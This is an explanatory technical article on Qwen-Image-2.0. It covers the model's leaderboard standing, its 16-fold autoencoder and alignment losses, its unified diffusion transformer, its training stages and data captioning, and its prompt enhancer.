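Design Hub's *AI‑Assisted Design Breakthrough* also reports 1,029 points and third place in generation. Dogra wrongly puts the model first.

The differences at the top are small. Nano Banana Pro's 21-point lead in generation means that voters would prefer its picture in about 53% of direct comparisons. Its 8-point lead in editing corresponds to 51%. Qwen-Image-2.0 is 32 points ahead of Qwen's own December editing model, so voters would choose the new model's edit about 55% of the time. Qwen achieved this modest improvement with a model that also generates pictures from text, but the samples suggest a larger one.

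One of The Decoder's two reservations is that Alibaba runs AI Arena. Blind voting keeps voters from favouring a familiar name, but the operator can still influence the result through its choice of prompts, voters and competing models. This influence needn't favour Qwen. For the August 2025 ranking, Alibaba's team left out prompts with Chinese text, its model's greatest strength.

The other reservation is that Qwen-Image-2.0 had far fewer votes than its main rivals in the generation ranking. When two models are nearly equal, n votes measure the winning share with a 95% margin of error of about 98/√n percentage points, and each percentage point is worth about 7 Elo points. The margin for the rating is therefore roughly

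margin in Elo points ≈ 680/√n

The margin of error would be about 7 points either way with 10,000 votes and about 21 with 1,000. The larger margin would cover both Qwen-Image-2.0's gap to first place in generation and its lead over fourth. The ratings put the model near the leading group, but its exact place was less certain than it looks in the table.

### LongCat-Image and GLM-Image

Two other Chinese companies released image models with an emphasis on accurate text that winter. Meituan released LongCat-Image, which has 6 billion parameters, in December 2025. Zhipu AI released GLM-Image, which has 16 billion parameters and a permissive MIT licence, in January 2026. The Decoder sees all three models as part of a trend among Chinese developers. Their sizes are hard to compare because developers don't always count the same parts. Qwen-Image-2.0, for example, has 7 billion parameters without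 its encoder and 15 billion with it.

Qwen merged its image generation and editing models two months after Meituan split its own model in two. Meituan blamed its editing data rather than the architecture, so the two decisions don't contradict each other, but they suggest that Qwen had found better editing data or a better way to use it.

Meituan had also published LongCat-Image's high score on rare Chinese characters, which would have been a useful comparison for Qwen's calligraphy. The coverage of the February launch includes no such score for Qwen-Image-2.0. The *Orchid Pavilion Preface* is a poor substitute because most of its characters are common.

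## May 2026: the autoencoder and the diffusion transformer

In May 2026, the Qwen team published technical details missing from the February launch announcement. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* describes the whole system. The *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* describes a family of autoencoders that came out of the same work. Qwen-Image-2.0 uses an intermediate version of the autoencoder, whose scores differ slightly from those of the finished family.

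The system has the same three parts as the first Qwen-Image. The team designed a new autoencoder, changed the diffusion transformer's internals, and replaced the condition encoder, Qwen2.5-VL, with Qwen3-VL.

### Three conflicting aims

An autoencoder for an image generator should compress pictures heavily, rebuild them accurately, and produce latents that a diffusion model can easily learn to generate. The Qwen team calls this last property "diffusability". Heavier compression loses fine detail, which extra channels can restore. The extra channels add almost no computation, because the transformer's first layer converts every token to a vector of fixed length. But the diffusion model must then predict more numbers in each cell, with more complicated relations between them, so it learns more slowly and makes worse pictures.

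The team measured both sides of this trade-off for its finished autoencoders and their competitors. For fidelity, it compressed and rebuilt photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and computed the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). With pixel values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / mean squared error)

A rise of 10 points therefore means a tenth of the squared error, and a rise of 3 points means about half.

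To measure diffusability, the team trained a standard research transformer on each autoencoder's latents for 80 passes through ImageNet. It then computed the FID, which measures how far the statistics of the generated pictures are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

| Autoencoder | Downsampling | Channels | PSNR of rebuilt photos | FID of generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Qwen-Image | 8-fold | 16 | 33.42 | 17.68 |
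| Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 | 16-fold | 64 | 32.72 | 9.52 |
| Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 | 16-fold | 128 | 35.90 | 10.29 |
| Step-Video-T2V | 16-fold | 64 | 31.54 | 33.53 |
| RAE-DINOv2-B | 16-fold | 768 | 19.24 | 6.64 |

Doubling the channels of the Qwen autoencoder from 64 to 128 raised the PSNR by more than 3 points but made the generated pictures slightly worse. Step-Video-T2V, the autoencoder of a video model, has the same 64 channels and 16-fold downsampling as the smaller Qwen version, yet its FID is more than three times as high. The number of channels alone therefore doesn't determine how hard a latent is to learn.

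RAE-DINOv2-B, at the opposite extreme, takes its latents from DINOv2, a network trained to recognise what pictures show. A diffusion model learns these latents easily, but the photographs rebuilt from them are poor.

The team ran these tests itself, on 256 × 256-pixel images and without text prompts. The results are only a rough guide to how each autoencoder would perform in a large text-to-image model.

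### The same amount of data on a smaller grid

Most open autoencoders shrink each side of a picture by a factor of 8 and use 16 channels. Qwen-Image-2.0 shrinks each side by 16 and uses 64 channels. For a picture of 2,048 × 2,048 pixels, the latents are

8-fold, 16 channels: 256 × 256 × 16 = 1,048,576 numbers

16-fold, 64 channels: 128 × 128 × 64 = 1,048,576 numbers

The new grid has a quarter as many cells, but each holds four times as many numbers, so the latent's total size is unchanged. If the team had kept 16 channels on the smaller grid, the latent would have held only 262,144 numbers. The Cosmos autoencoder that destroyed most small text also used 16-fold downsampling with 16 channels.

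### The missing patch size

A smaller grid doesn't necessarily mean fewer tokens. A diffusion transformer can treat each latent cell as a token, or it can first group the cells into square patches. If p is the number of cells along each side of a patch, then

number of tokens = (H / fp) × (W / fp)

The first Qwen-Image has f = 8 and p = 2, so each of its tokens covers 16 × 16 pixels. The settings in Hugging Face's documentation page *QwenImageTransformer2DModel* confirm the patch size and show that each token enters the transformer as 64 numbers (four cells with 16 channels each).

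The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* doesn't give the new model's patch size. For a 2,048 × 2,048 picture, the two most likely values lead to very different results:

| Model | Patch size | Pixels per token | Numbers per token | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Qwen-Image | 2 | 16 × 16 | 64 | 16,384 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0, if p = 1 | 1 | 16 × 16 | 64 | 16,384 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0, if p = 2 | 2 | 32 × 32 | 256 | 4,096 |

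With p = 2, the new model would have a quarter as many image tokens as the first. Comparing every image token with every other would take about 17 million comparisons per layer instead of 268 million, a sixteenth as many. The rest of the transformer's work is proportional to the number of tokens, so the total work would fall by a factor of between 4 and 16.

With p = 1, the higher compression would save no tokens compared with the first model, because the autoencoder would take over the grouping that the transformer used to do.

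The evidence is mixed. The team says it chose 16-fold downsampling to speed up the transformer's training, which suggests fewer tokens. But the *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* gives the number of tokens as HW/f², the formula for p = 1. The team also used p = 1 for 16-fold autoencoders and p = 2 for 8-fold ones in its ImageNet tests. Qwen had not released the model's weights when the reports came out, according to The Decoder's article on the main report, so outsiders couldn't look up p as they can for the first model.

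Even with p = 1, the new autoencoder could improve the model. In the ImageNet tests, the 8-fold and 16-fold latents both gave the transformer 256 tokens per picture, and the FID was 9.52 with the new 64-channel autoencoder, compared with 17.68 with the old one. With p = 1, the main benefit would be latents that are easier to learn, and any speedup over the first model would have to come from the smaller transformer.

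### Shortcuts for fine detail

The encoder half of an autoencoder shrinks a picture in several stages, and each stage can discard detail that the next one needs. The team added shortcuts that carry information past these stages. The shortcuts have no learned weights and only rearrange the numbers. For example, they turn a block of 2 × 2 pixels with three colour values each into one cell with 12 values, which shrinks the grid without losing any values.

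The network adds the rearranged input to the output of the stages that the shortcut skips:

result = rearranged input + learned correction

The learned layers then only have to produce the correction, so they don't have to recover the fine detail. The autoencoder still has to compress the 768 colour values in each block of 16 × 16 pixels into a latent cell of 64 numbers.

The Qwen team trained three versions of a 16-fold, 64-channel autoencoder from scratch and compared them. One had no shortcuts, one had short shortcuts around single stages, and one had a long shortcut from the pixels to the deeper layers. The version with the long shortcut learned fastest, so the team used that design throughout the finished family. The team mentions shortcuts in Qwen-Image-2.0's autoencoder but doesn't say which kind.

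The shortcuts go around the layers that lead to the latent, and no detail bypasses the latent itself. The Decoder's description of them as going around the bottleneck could suggest otherwise. The decoder half has to rebuild the picture from the latent alone, since the diffusion transformer will produce only a latent for a new picture.

The new autoencoder is also larger than the old one, with a greater share of its parameters in the decoder. Its encoder has 79 million parameters and its decoder 259 million, compared with 54 and 73 million in the first model. A small encoder saves time during training, when it has to process huge numbers of pictures. The decoder runs only once for each generated picture, so the team could make it bigger without slowing generation much. The finished family has no attention layers, because comparing every position in a large picture with every other would take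 too much time and memory. The team saw no significant loss of quality without them.

### Giving the latent a structure

An autoencoder trained only to reconstruct images can store information in any form its decoder can use. *DA-VAE* (2026), a study of how to add channels to an existing autoencoder, reports that with this training the extra channels tend to fill with noisy residual information. A diffusion model would then have to learn to generate that information too.

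The Qwen team therefore followed an earlier autoencoder, VA-VAE, in adding a semantic alignment loss, a penalty that pushes the latent towards the features of a vision network. The finished family uses DINOv2 as that network. The team found that a middle layer worked better than the last layer, because its features vary more smoothly across the picture.

For each position in the grid, DINOv2 provides a vector f. A learned matrix converts the latent at the same position into a vector z′ of the same length. The training program then computes their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The penalty for that position is

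max(0, 1 − cos(z′, f) − m)

where m is a margin of tolerated difference. Suppose the similarity is 0.7. With a margin of 0.1, the penalty is 1 − 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.2, so training pushes the latent closer to DINOv2. With a margin of 0.4, the penalty is zero, and the latent can stay as it is.

A further penalty compares pairs of positions, p and q:

max(0, |cos(z′_p, z′_q) − cos(f_p, f_q)| − m)

If DINOv2 gives two patches of a cat's fur a similarity of 0.9 but their latents have a similarity of only 0.5, a margin of 0.1 leaves a penalty of 0.3. This teaches the latent which parts of a picture belong together. (The margins here are only examples.)

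The team starts with small margins, which give the latent an orderly structure, and widens them during training so that it can record more detail. *WithinVAE* (2026), a study of autoencoders that learn such structure without an outside network, gives a reason why keeping the margins small would do harm. Recognition networks learn to ignore many differences in appearance that an autoencoder needs to rebuild the picture. For instance, a network can recognise a shop sign equally well in two fonts without recording the exact strokes. RAE-DINOv2-B fits this explanation, since its latents are easy to learn but its reconstructions are poor.

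### The losses that the team dropped

In the finished family, the complete training loss has three parts:

total loss = pixel error + a · perceptual error + b · alignment error

The pixel error is the average absolute difference between the original and rebuilt pixel values. The perceptual error compares how a vision network responds to the two pictures. The weights a and b set the balance.

Many autoencoders are also trained with an adversarial loss, which comes from a second network, the discriminator, that learns to distinguish reconstructions from real images. Training the autoencoder to fool the discriminator usually makes its reconstructions sharper. With its first model, the Qwen team noticed that the discriminator stopped giving useful guidance once the reconstructions became good. For Qwen-Image-2.0, the team calls the adversarial loss "largely redundant" in large-scale training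 and omits it to make training more stable.

The team also removed the KL loss, a common penalty that pushes latent values towards a normal distribution, from the final autoencoder family. DINOv2's features don't necessarily follow that distribution, so the penalty conflicted with aligning the latents to them. The team reports that this conflict worsened the alignment and slowed the later training of the diffusion model.

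### How much detail survives

The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* compares the autoencoder inside the model with nine others, on ImageNet photographs and on the team's own collection of pictures full of text. All the pictures measured 256 × 256 pixels. These are seven of the ten results:

| Autoencoder | Downsampling | Channels | PSNR, photos | PSNR, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Qwen-Image | 8-fold | 16 | 33.42 | 36.63 |
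| HunyuanVideo | 8-fold | 16 | 33.21 | 32.83 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 8-fold | 16 | 32.84 | 32.65 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | 16-fold | 64 | 33.42 | 32.81 |
| Step-Video-T2V | 16-fold | 64 | 31.54 | 29.62 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 16-fold | 32 | 31.08 | 29.23 |
| Wan2.2 | 16-fold | 48 | 31.30 | 28.19 |

On photographs, the new autoencoder matches the first model's PSNR exactly. On text it is 3.82 points behind, which corresponds to

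10^(3.82/10) ≈ 2.4

times the squared error. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, the typical error per pixel rises from about 3.8 to 5.8.

Among the 16-fold designs, however, the new autoencoder leads by a wide margin. Step-Video-T2V, the next best on text, has about twice the squared error. The new autoencoder is also level with HunyuanVideo and FLUX.1-dev, which compress each side only half as much.

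The first model's latent for these pictures holds as many numbers as the new one's, so size can't explain why the new autoencoder does worse on text. The alignment loss may be part of the reason, since it uses some of the latent's capacity to represent what a picture shows. The first model's decoder was also trained specially on text, though the team trained the new autoencoder on similar documents.

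### What this means for small text

Squared error is a poor measure of legibility, so the text-recognition test in the *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* is more informative. Its crops show Chinese characters about 16 pixels wide and English characters about 10 pixels wide.

In this test, the finished 64-channel autoencoder scored 0.9244, compared with 0.9073 for the first Qwen-Image's autoencoder. On average, the recognised text differed from the original by about 7.6 edits per 100 characters with the new autoencoder and 9.3 with the old one. Some of these edits are only misplaced spaces. The new autoencoder also had a higher PSNR on these documents, 26.00 against 24.94.

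One report shows a loss on text and the other a small gain, but they tested different versions of the new autoencoder on different pictures. Neither gives a text-recognition score for the version inside Qwen-Image-2.0. The safest reading is that the new model preserves small print about as well as the old one, without a clear improvement or the collapse that 16-fold downsampling caused in some other autoencoders.

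Very small print remains a weak point in either case. Even the finished autoencoder incorrectly reconstructs some Chinese characters that are 16 pixels wide, before the diffusion transformer adds any errors. The latent has only about 64 numbers for each character of that size. It has around 800 for a character 57 pixels wide, as in a long piece of calligraphy that fills a quarter of a 2K picture, so mistakes at that size more likely come from the transformer.

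The team's 128-channel autoencoder preserved more than the 64-channel one. It scored 0.9617 on the same test, higher than every 8-fold autoencoder the team tried. But its latents were slightly harder to learn, and the 64-channel design keeps the latent at the usual total size.

To teach the autoencoders small characters, the team generated documents with letters and characters 5 to 20 pixels high. They placed this text on backgrounds from ordinary photographs because black text on a white background had prepared the autoencoders poorly for real pictures, where text often lies over a complicated texture.

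### One sequence for text and pictures

Qwen3-VL first turns each piece of text in a request, and each part of any source picture, into a vector. Its weights stayed frozen during training, like those of the first model's encoder.

The transformer receives only the text vectors. For the source pictures, it gets the autoencoder's latents in place of Qwen3-VL's vectors:

sequence = [latents of the source pictures, Qwen3-VL's vectors for the text]

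This sequence also includes the noisy latent of the new picture. The first editing model encoded the source picture twice, giving the transformer Qwen2.5-VL's vectors for it along with its latent. Qwen-Image-2.0 leaves out those vectors, which makes the sequence shorter.

Information Qwen3-VL extracts from a source picture can still reach the transformer indirectly. According to The Decoder's description of the architecture diagram, Qwen3-VL processes a fixed instruction, the source picture and the user's prompt. If they enter in that order, the vector for each word of the prompt can depend on the picture before it. In the request "make the dog's collar red", the vector for "collar" could carry information about which dog and collar the user means.

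The first Qwen-Image had two sets of weights in every layer, one for text tokens and one for image tokens. Qwen-Image-2.0 processes both in what the team calls a "unified stream". This may account for much of the reduction from 20 billion to 7 billion parameters. The two sets were about equally large, so sharing one would leave roughly 10 billion parameters with the same number and width of layers. The rest of the reduction would have to come from other changes, such as fewer or smaller layers, but the report doesn't give their number or size.

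The team kept the first model's scheme for encoding token positions, MSRoPE, which places the prompt along the image's diagonal.

### Modulation by multiplication only

A diffusion transformer has to behave differently at high and low noise levels. Designers usually achieve this through modulation, in which a small network turns the noise level t into factors that adjust the signal h inside every layer. The usual form has a scale α and a shift β:

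h′ = αh + β

Qwen-Image-2.0 keeps only the scale:

h′ = αh

If h = 2, α = 1.5 and β = −0.5, the usual form gives 2.5 and the simpler one gives 3. The simpler form can amplify a signal, weaken it or reverse its sign, but it can't create one, because zero stays zero at any scale. The shift in the usual form would turn that zero into −0.5 in every token, regardless of what the token represents.

The team lists this change among those that stabilise joint training on text and images. It also removes the parameters that compute the shifts. The report does not compare otherwise identical models with and without the shift, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

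### SwiGLU and extreme activations

During joint training on text and images, the team saw some activations, the numbers passed between layers, grow extremely large. Neurons can then saturate early, which means their output hardly changes when their input does, and they learn very little from further examples.

As a remedy, the team used SwiGLU in the part of each layer that processes every token on its own. SwiGLU sends the input x through two learned linear projections, Φ₁ and Φ₂, and lets one control the other:

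h = Φ₁(x) · σ(Φ₂(x))

The multiplication applies separately to each number in the vector. The function σ, called SiLU, is

σ(u) = u / (1 + e^(−u))

SiLU returns almost u itself when u is large and positive, and almost zero when u is large and negative. Suppose Φ₁(x) = 3. If Φ₂(x) = 4, then σ(4) ≈ 3.93 and the output is about 11.8. If Φ₂(x) = −4, then σ(−4) ≈ −0.07 and the output is about −0.2. Φ₂ therefore works like a gate that can pass or suppress a value from Φ₁, depending on the token.

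It isn't obvious from the formula why SwiGLU should prevent extreme values. Its output has no upper limit, and because it multiplies two projections, doubling both in the example raises the output from about 11.8 to 48. Any reduction in extreme values must come from how the network learns to use the gate. The report presents the problem and the remedy as practical experience and doesn't show activations before and after the change. SwiGLU was a natural choice because it is common in large language models, but there is little evidence for this particular benefit.

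The model has another safeguard in its attention, called QK-Norm, which the first Qwen-Image also used. It rescales two tokens' vectors to a standard size before the model compares them, so that extreme values don't let a few tokens dominate all the others.

### A new picture, step by step

Suppose a user asks for a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel picture of a café window with the words "Open until nine". The numbers below assume a patch size of 1.

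1. Qwen3-VL reads the fixed instruction and the prompt once and turns them into, say, 40 vectors.
2. The sampling program fills a grid of 64 × 64 cells with random noise, 64 numbers per cell. This gives 4,096 image tokens. There is no source picture to encode.
3. The transformer receives 4,136 tokens, 4,096 for the image and 40 for the text. In each layer, every token can draw on all the others, so the cells that will become the sign can draw on the vectors for "Open until nine".
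4. A final projection layer turns each image token into 64 velocities, one for every number in its cell. The sampling program moves the noisy grid a small distance in the opposite direction.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has taken 40 denoising steps. The text vectors from Qwen3-VL stay the same throughout.
6. The autoencoder's decoder turns the finished grid into pixels.

### An edit with two source pictures

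In one of the team's examples, the model receives pictures of a cat and a hat. It is told to place a carrot on the left and a tissue on the right in front of the cat, and to put the hat on the cat's head without changing its expression or posture. Suppose both pictures and the result each measure 1,024 × 1,024 pixels.

Qwen3-VL processes the two pictures together with the instruction, so its text vectors can connect "the hat from the second picture" with the right object. The autoencoder's encoder, which was not used in the café example, turns each source picture into a separate latent of 64 × 64 cells. These latents contain the colour and pattern of the fur and the exact shape of the hat.

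The new picture again begins as a grid of noise. If the instruction takes up 60 tokens, the transformer receives

4,096 (new picture) + 4,096 (cat) + 4,096 (hat) + 60 (text) = 12,348 tokens

This is about three times as many tokens as for the café window, so the transformer makes about nine times as many comparisons between them. An edit with two large source pictures therefore takes much more computation than a new picture of the same size.

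The same layers, with the same weights, then predict velocities for the new picture, and the sampling program updates only that picture's grid. The cat and hat latents stay free of noise, so the transformer can use them at every step. It has to take the cat's fur from one and the hat from the other, and generate the carrot, the tissue and the shadow under the hat without a reference image. After the last step, the same decoder produces the finished picture.

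Qwen-Image-2.0 is "unified" in that the same network generates and edits images, with no separate mode for editing. It edits when the sequence contains one or more source pictures and otherwise generates a new image. A user who generates the café window and then wants to change the sign can send the picture back to the same model.

The team had already trained one network on both image generation and editing for the *Qwen-Image Technical Report*, but then released separate models. Qwen-Image-2.0 replaces the two with a single set of weights that is good enough at both tasks. This advance depends mainly on training and only partly on the architecture.

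Although the model is called unified, Qwen3-VL, the autoencoder and the diffusion transformer are separate networks, as they are in the later open model Qwen-Image-2.1. Unsloth offers a compressed version of that model for home computers, *Qwen-Image-2.1-GGUF*, and explains on the download page that the file contains only the diffusion transformer, so users also need the autoencoder and Qwen3-VL.

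## May 2026: training data, training stages and prompt rewriting

A diffusion model learns from pictures paired with descriptions, so its abilities depend on which pictures the developers collect and how they describe them. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* explains how the Qwen team captioned and filtered its data, in what order it trained the model, and how a prompt enhancer turns users' short requests into detailed prompts, but discloses much less about the data itself.

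### Pictures and edits

For text-to-image generation, the team collected captioned photographs, graphic designs, artworks and synthetic images. The photographs cover portraits, landscapes and objects, including rare subjects. The team added slides, posters and rendered graphics to give users more control over layout and style.

Some of the editing examples have a single source picture and change an attribute such as colour, replace the background, change the style, edit text, alter the picture's structure or restore a damaged picture. Others have several source pictures and train the model to combine subjects, carry a style from one picture to another, or keep a subject the same in a new scene.

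The team says it wanted source and target pictures that match reliably. If a training example for "give her a red hat" also changed the lighting, the model would learn that it can change the lighting when asked for an edit like this.

The report doesn't give the size of the dataset or the sources of the pictures. For the first Qwen-Image model, the team at least disclosed that it had billions of captioned pictures. Other developers share more. *Lens* (2026), a report on another text-to-image model, names its main training set, Lens-800M, and includes the exact instruction used to produce its captions.

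Qwen doesn't say how many editing examples it had or how many were artificial, which is the biggest gap in what it disclosed. Editing data was the reason Meituan had split LongCat-Image into two models.

It is also unclear what "synthetic" means here. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* says the team excluded pictures made by other AI models from the training data for its first model, but the new report doesn't repeat this rule.

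### Four kinds of caption

The text that accompanies a picture on the web is often a poor description of it. *MONET* (2026), which presents an open dataset for training image models, found that original web captions sometimes missed a picture's content entirely. Developers therefore often have vision-language models write new captions. The Qwen team designed four kinds:

- General captions describe any picture in ordinary language, including its objects, setting, spatial relationships and visible text. They vary in length and language.
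- Text captions are for slides, comics, posters and teaching materials. They concentrate on the exact wording, the layout and the symbols.
- Knowledge captions add background information that the picture doesn't show.
- Structured captions list the elements of a diagram or flowchart, their attributes and the relations between them.

For example, imagine a slide about refunds with a flowchart. A general caption might be:

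> A white slide titled "Refunds" shows three blue boxes in a row, labeled "Request", "Check receipt" and "Pay". Below them is a red box labeled "Reject". Arrows connect the boxes.

A structured caption of the same slide might be:

> Title: "Refunds"
> Blue boxes, left to right: "Request", "Check receipt", "Pay"
> Red box, below: "Reject"
> Arrows: "Request" → "Check receipt"; "Check receipt" → "Pay"; "Check receipt" → "Reject"

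Both captions contain every word on the slide, but only the structured one records where each arrow begins and ends. A model trained only on general captions could learn that flowcharts contain arrows without learning that their direction matters.

Knowledge captions identify the specific things in an image. A general caption might describe a tower with yellow roofs, while a knowledge caption could add that it is the Yellow Crane Tower in Wuhan. Without the name, the model can't learn what to draw when a user asks for that building. For its first model, the team had kept some of the original web captions because, although unreliable, they named plants and cartoon characters that the captioning model didn't always recognise.

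The team also seems to have changed how it handles pictures full of text. Its filters for the first model removed pictures with very dense or very small text, but its description of the new filters includes no such step, and text captions are meant for such pictures.

The report doesn't compare models trained with and without each kind of caption, so the effect of each is unknown. In a related test, *i1* (2026), a report on an openly documented image model, found that training with five different captions per picture gave better results, especially when there were few pictures.

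### Six data stages in three training phases

The team describes its data in six stages and its training in three phases. It doesn't say which stages belong to which phase, but the image sizes suggest which ones go together. A step in this table is one update of the model's weights, not a denoising step.

| | Pre-training | Continual pre-training | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data stages | 1 to 3 | 4 and 5 | 6 |
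| Training steps | 700,000 | 250,000 | 10,000 |
| Picture size (pixels per side) | 256, 512 | 512, 1,024, 2,048 | 512, 1,024, 2,048 |
| Examples per step (batch size) | 32,000, 16,000 | 16,000, 8,000, 4,000 | 16,000, 8,000, 4,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0.00001 |
| Generation to editing data | 9:1 | 7:3 | 7:3 |

Stage 1 uses only captioned pictures, at 256 × 256 pixels. Eight filters screen for damaged files, pictures that are too small, duplicates, inappropriate content, wrongly rotated pictures, pictures with unusually little or much visual information, captions that don't fit their picture, and captions of unsuitable length. Stage 2 adds the editing examples at the same size. Stage 3 raises the resolution to 512 pixels and adds the synthetic data.

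Stage 4 mixes pictures of 512 and 1,024 pixels. Faults that hardly show at 256 pixels are visible at these sizes, so new filters remove pictures with low quality, poor composition or heavy compression. Stage 5 adds pictures of 2,048 pixels, the model's full output size. For stage 6, the team applies the earlier filters with stricter thresholds, balances the categories and selects pictures by hand for their appearance.

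The learning rate, which determines how much each training step changes the weights, falls to a fifth of its initial value in the second phase and to a tenth in the third. The team kept the final changes small to improve fine detail while preserving the model's knowledge of the world.

The share of editing data rises from 10% to 30%. Editing examples are added only in stage 2, so the 9:1 ratio must be either an average for pre-training or the ratio after stage 1. The team says the later 7:3 mixture strengthened editing while preserving generation quality, but it doesn't compare this mixture with other ratios.

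### How many examples the model saw

Multiplying the number of steps by the batch size gives the number of examples the model saw. The team doesn't say how many steps it spent at each picture size, so the calculation gives a range for each phase:

pre-training: 700,000 × 16,000 to 32,000 = 11.2 to 22.4 billion

continual pre-training: 250,000 × 4,000 to 16,000 = 1 to 4 billion

supervised fine-tuning: 10,000 × 4,000 to 16,000 = 40 to 160 million

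The model trained on a total of about 12.2 to 26.6 billion examples, counting repeats. The dataset itself is smaller, because a model usually trains on the same example several times. If it had 2 billion different examples, for instance, the model would have trained on each about 6 to 13 times on average.

If the published ratios apply to whole phases, between 1.4 and 3.5 billion of the examples were edits. Even if there were 100 million different edits, each would have appeared in training 14 to 35 times on average. UniLiP used only 1.5 million editing samples, so the Qwen team either had far more editing data or repeated it many times.

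The number of examples also makes the second phase, continual pre-training, look less important than it was. Each time an image's side length doubles, the batch size halves but each image has four times as many pixels, so a step at 2,048 pixels per side covers eight times as many pixels as a step at 256. Depending on how the team divided the steps among resolutions, the model may have processed more pixels in this phase than in the much longer first one.

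### Sorting failures by cause

Because adding more data doesn't fix every fault, the team built a largely automatic loop that collects the model's failures, sorts them by cause and prepares the next round of training. The failures come from standard tests, targeted searches for bad results, and user feedback.

The loop distinguishes three causes of failure. If the problem is in the reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for better pictures, the system adjusts the rewards. For example, Xu and colleagues gave accuracy more weight for prompts that ask for written text. If the model lacks knowledge, the system looks for new training examples. If the model has the ability but the prompt was unclear, the system uses the enhancer to improve the prompt.

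Suppose a user asks for a woman playing a pipa, a pear-shaped Chinese lute, and the model draws a guitar.

1. The user reports the bad picture, and the case enters the loop.
2. A search engine compares the request with the training data and finds very few pipas. The system concludes that the model lacks knowledge.
3. The search engine collects related prompts and turns them into a more varied set, such as a pipa on a stand or a close-up of a player's hands. The system uses them to prepare new training examples.
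4. People review these examples and remove bad ones.
5. The next round of training includes the new examples, and the team tests the updated model for the same fault.

If the search had found thousands of pipas, the problem would probably have another cause. The model might draw the instrument correctly from a description of its shape but not from its name alone, in which case the enhancer could add the description to the prompt.

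Sorting the failures correctly is the difficult part, and the team doesn't explain how the system does it. A mistake could waste a round of training, for example by adding pictures of pipas when the model had already learned what they look like. The report contains no figures on how often the sorting is right or how much the model improved in each round.

The Decoder notes that, according to the report, people do only the final review and filtering. This applies only to the loop, because the team also selected pictures by hand for supervised fine-tuning and used human ratings to train its reward models.

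### Teaching a language model to write prompts

The team trained the image model on detailed captions, but users often type only a few words. The prompt enhancer rewrites these short prompts to be more like the captions. The team built it on Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters, and trained it for both generation and editing.

Training the enhancer required examples of casual requests paired with detailed prompts. The team created these pairs by taking detailed captions and making them vaguer, which is easier than working out what a user had in mind when typing a short request.

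A language model first assigns each caption to one of four categories: general, portrait, text or complex text. The system then randomly picks ways of making it vaguer that suit the category. It might remove the lighting, texture, layout or background, simplify the style, or make the wording more casual. Here is how this could work for a picture of a cat:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None (detailed caption) | A ginger cat sleeps on a wooden windowsill. Low evening sun gives its fur a golden edge. Behind the glass, a wet street is out of focus. |
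| Remove the lighting | A ginger cat sleeps on a wooden windowsill. Behind the glass, a wet street is out of focus. |
| Remove the background | A ginger cat sleeps on a wooden windowsill. |
| Make the wording casual | ginger cat napping by the window pls |

The same changes form a line of reasoning when their order is reversed. For example, the user wants a ginger cat asleep by a window, so the prompt should say where it lies. The window needs a view, and a blurred wet street would keep attention on the cat. The scene also needs light, and low evening sun would suit a nap. The training example consists of the casual request, this reasoning and the original caption. The enhancer learns to write the reasoning and the caption from the request alone.

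The casual request fits many other pictures, such as a cat in the morning light above a garden. The enhancer can't recover what a particular user imagined, so it learns to make plausible choices.

Editing requests need fewer invented details because the source picture already shows most of the scene. For these requests, the team had a multimodal language model shorten long instructions, without randomly removing details. If an enhancer added evening sun to the instruction "remove the lamp", the edit would change things the user wanted to keep.

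### Scoring the prompts by their pictures

Because a well-written prompt can still produce a poor picture, the enhancer goes through a second round of training. It writes several prompts for the same request, and an image model with fixed weights generates a picture from each. A multimodal language model rates the pictures for consistency and attractiveness, and fixed rules check the text.

Suppose a user wants a poster for a bakery that opens at 7. The enhancer writes three prompts, and the pictures made from them score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3. The third picture is attractive, but its prompt gives the opening time as 8. The average score is 0.6, so training makes the first two prompts more likely and the third less likely.

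The result depends on how well the scores reflect what users want. If no rule covered the opening time, the third prompt might win because its picture is attractive. The report doesn't list the rules or the weight of each score.

### Who writes the poem?

The team illustrates the enhancer with pairs of pictures, one made from the original request and one from the enhanced prompt. One request is for a Chinese ink painting with the complete text of "Yellow Crane Tower" at the top left, but the request includes only the poem's title. The best-known poem of that name, by the Tang dynasty writer Cui Hao, has 56 characters.

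Without the enhancer, the text in the image is garbled, and the characters of the title appear twice. Qwen-Image-2.0 can draw Chinese characters, but in this example it couldn't supply the poem's text. A language model is much more likely to reproduce such a famous poem correctly. Once the language model adds the text to the prompt, the image model only has to copy and arrange it.

Another request is for a 4 × 4 sudoku with three empty cells. The picture needs 13 numbers that obey the rules. A language model can work these out and specify them cell by cell, so the image model doesn't need to apply the rules itself.

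Many of the model's best-known text samples don't depend on this help. The prompt for the *Orchid Pavilion Preface* in the technical report contains the whole text, and so do the instructions for adding poems to photographs. The image model only has to render the words it is given, but several competing models made obvious mistakes with the same prompts.

So the image model is mainly responsible for drawing text, and the language model for choosing the words. A user who supplies the exact text relies mostly on the image model, while one who asks for "a slide about the history of tea" relies on both.

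The only evidence for the enhancer in the May report is these chosen pictures. The team says the enhancer "consistently improves" the results, but gives no scores and doesn't say how often an enhanced prompt led to a worse picture.

### Later tests with scores

Two later papers from the Qwen team include measurements. In June, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-Agent*, combined image models with a language model that plans the picture, reasons about the request, searches the web, writes a detailed prompt and checks the result. They tested the system on 730 tasks, each with a checklist. A picture passed only if it met every item on its list. The overall scores, out of 100, separate the contributions of the two models:

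| Image model | Alone | With GPT-5.5 as the language model |
|---|---|---|
| First Qwen-Image | 9.4 | 28.3 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | 17.4 | 45.4 |

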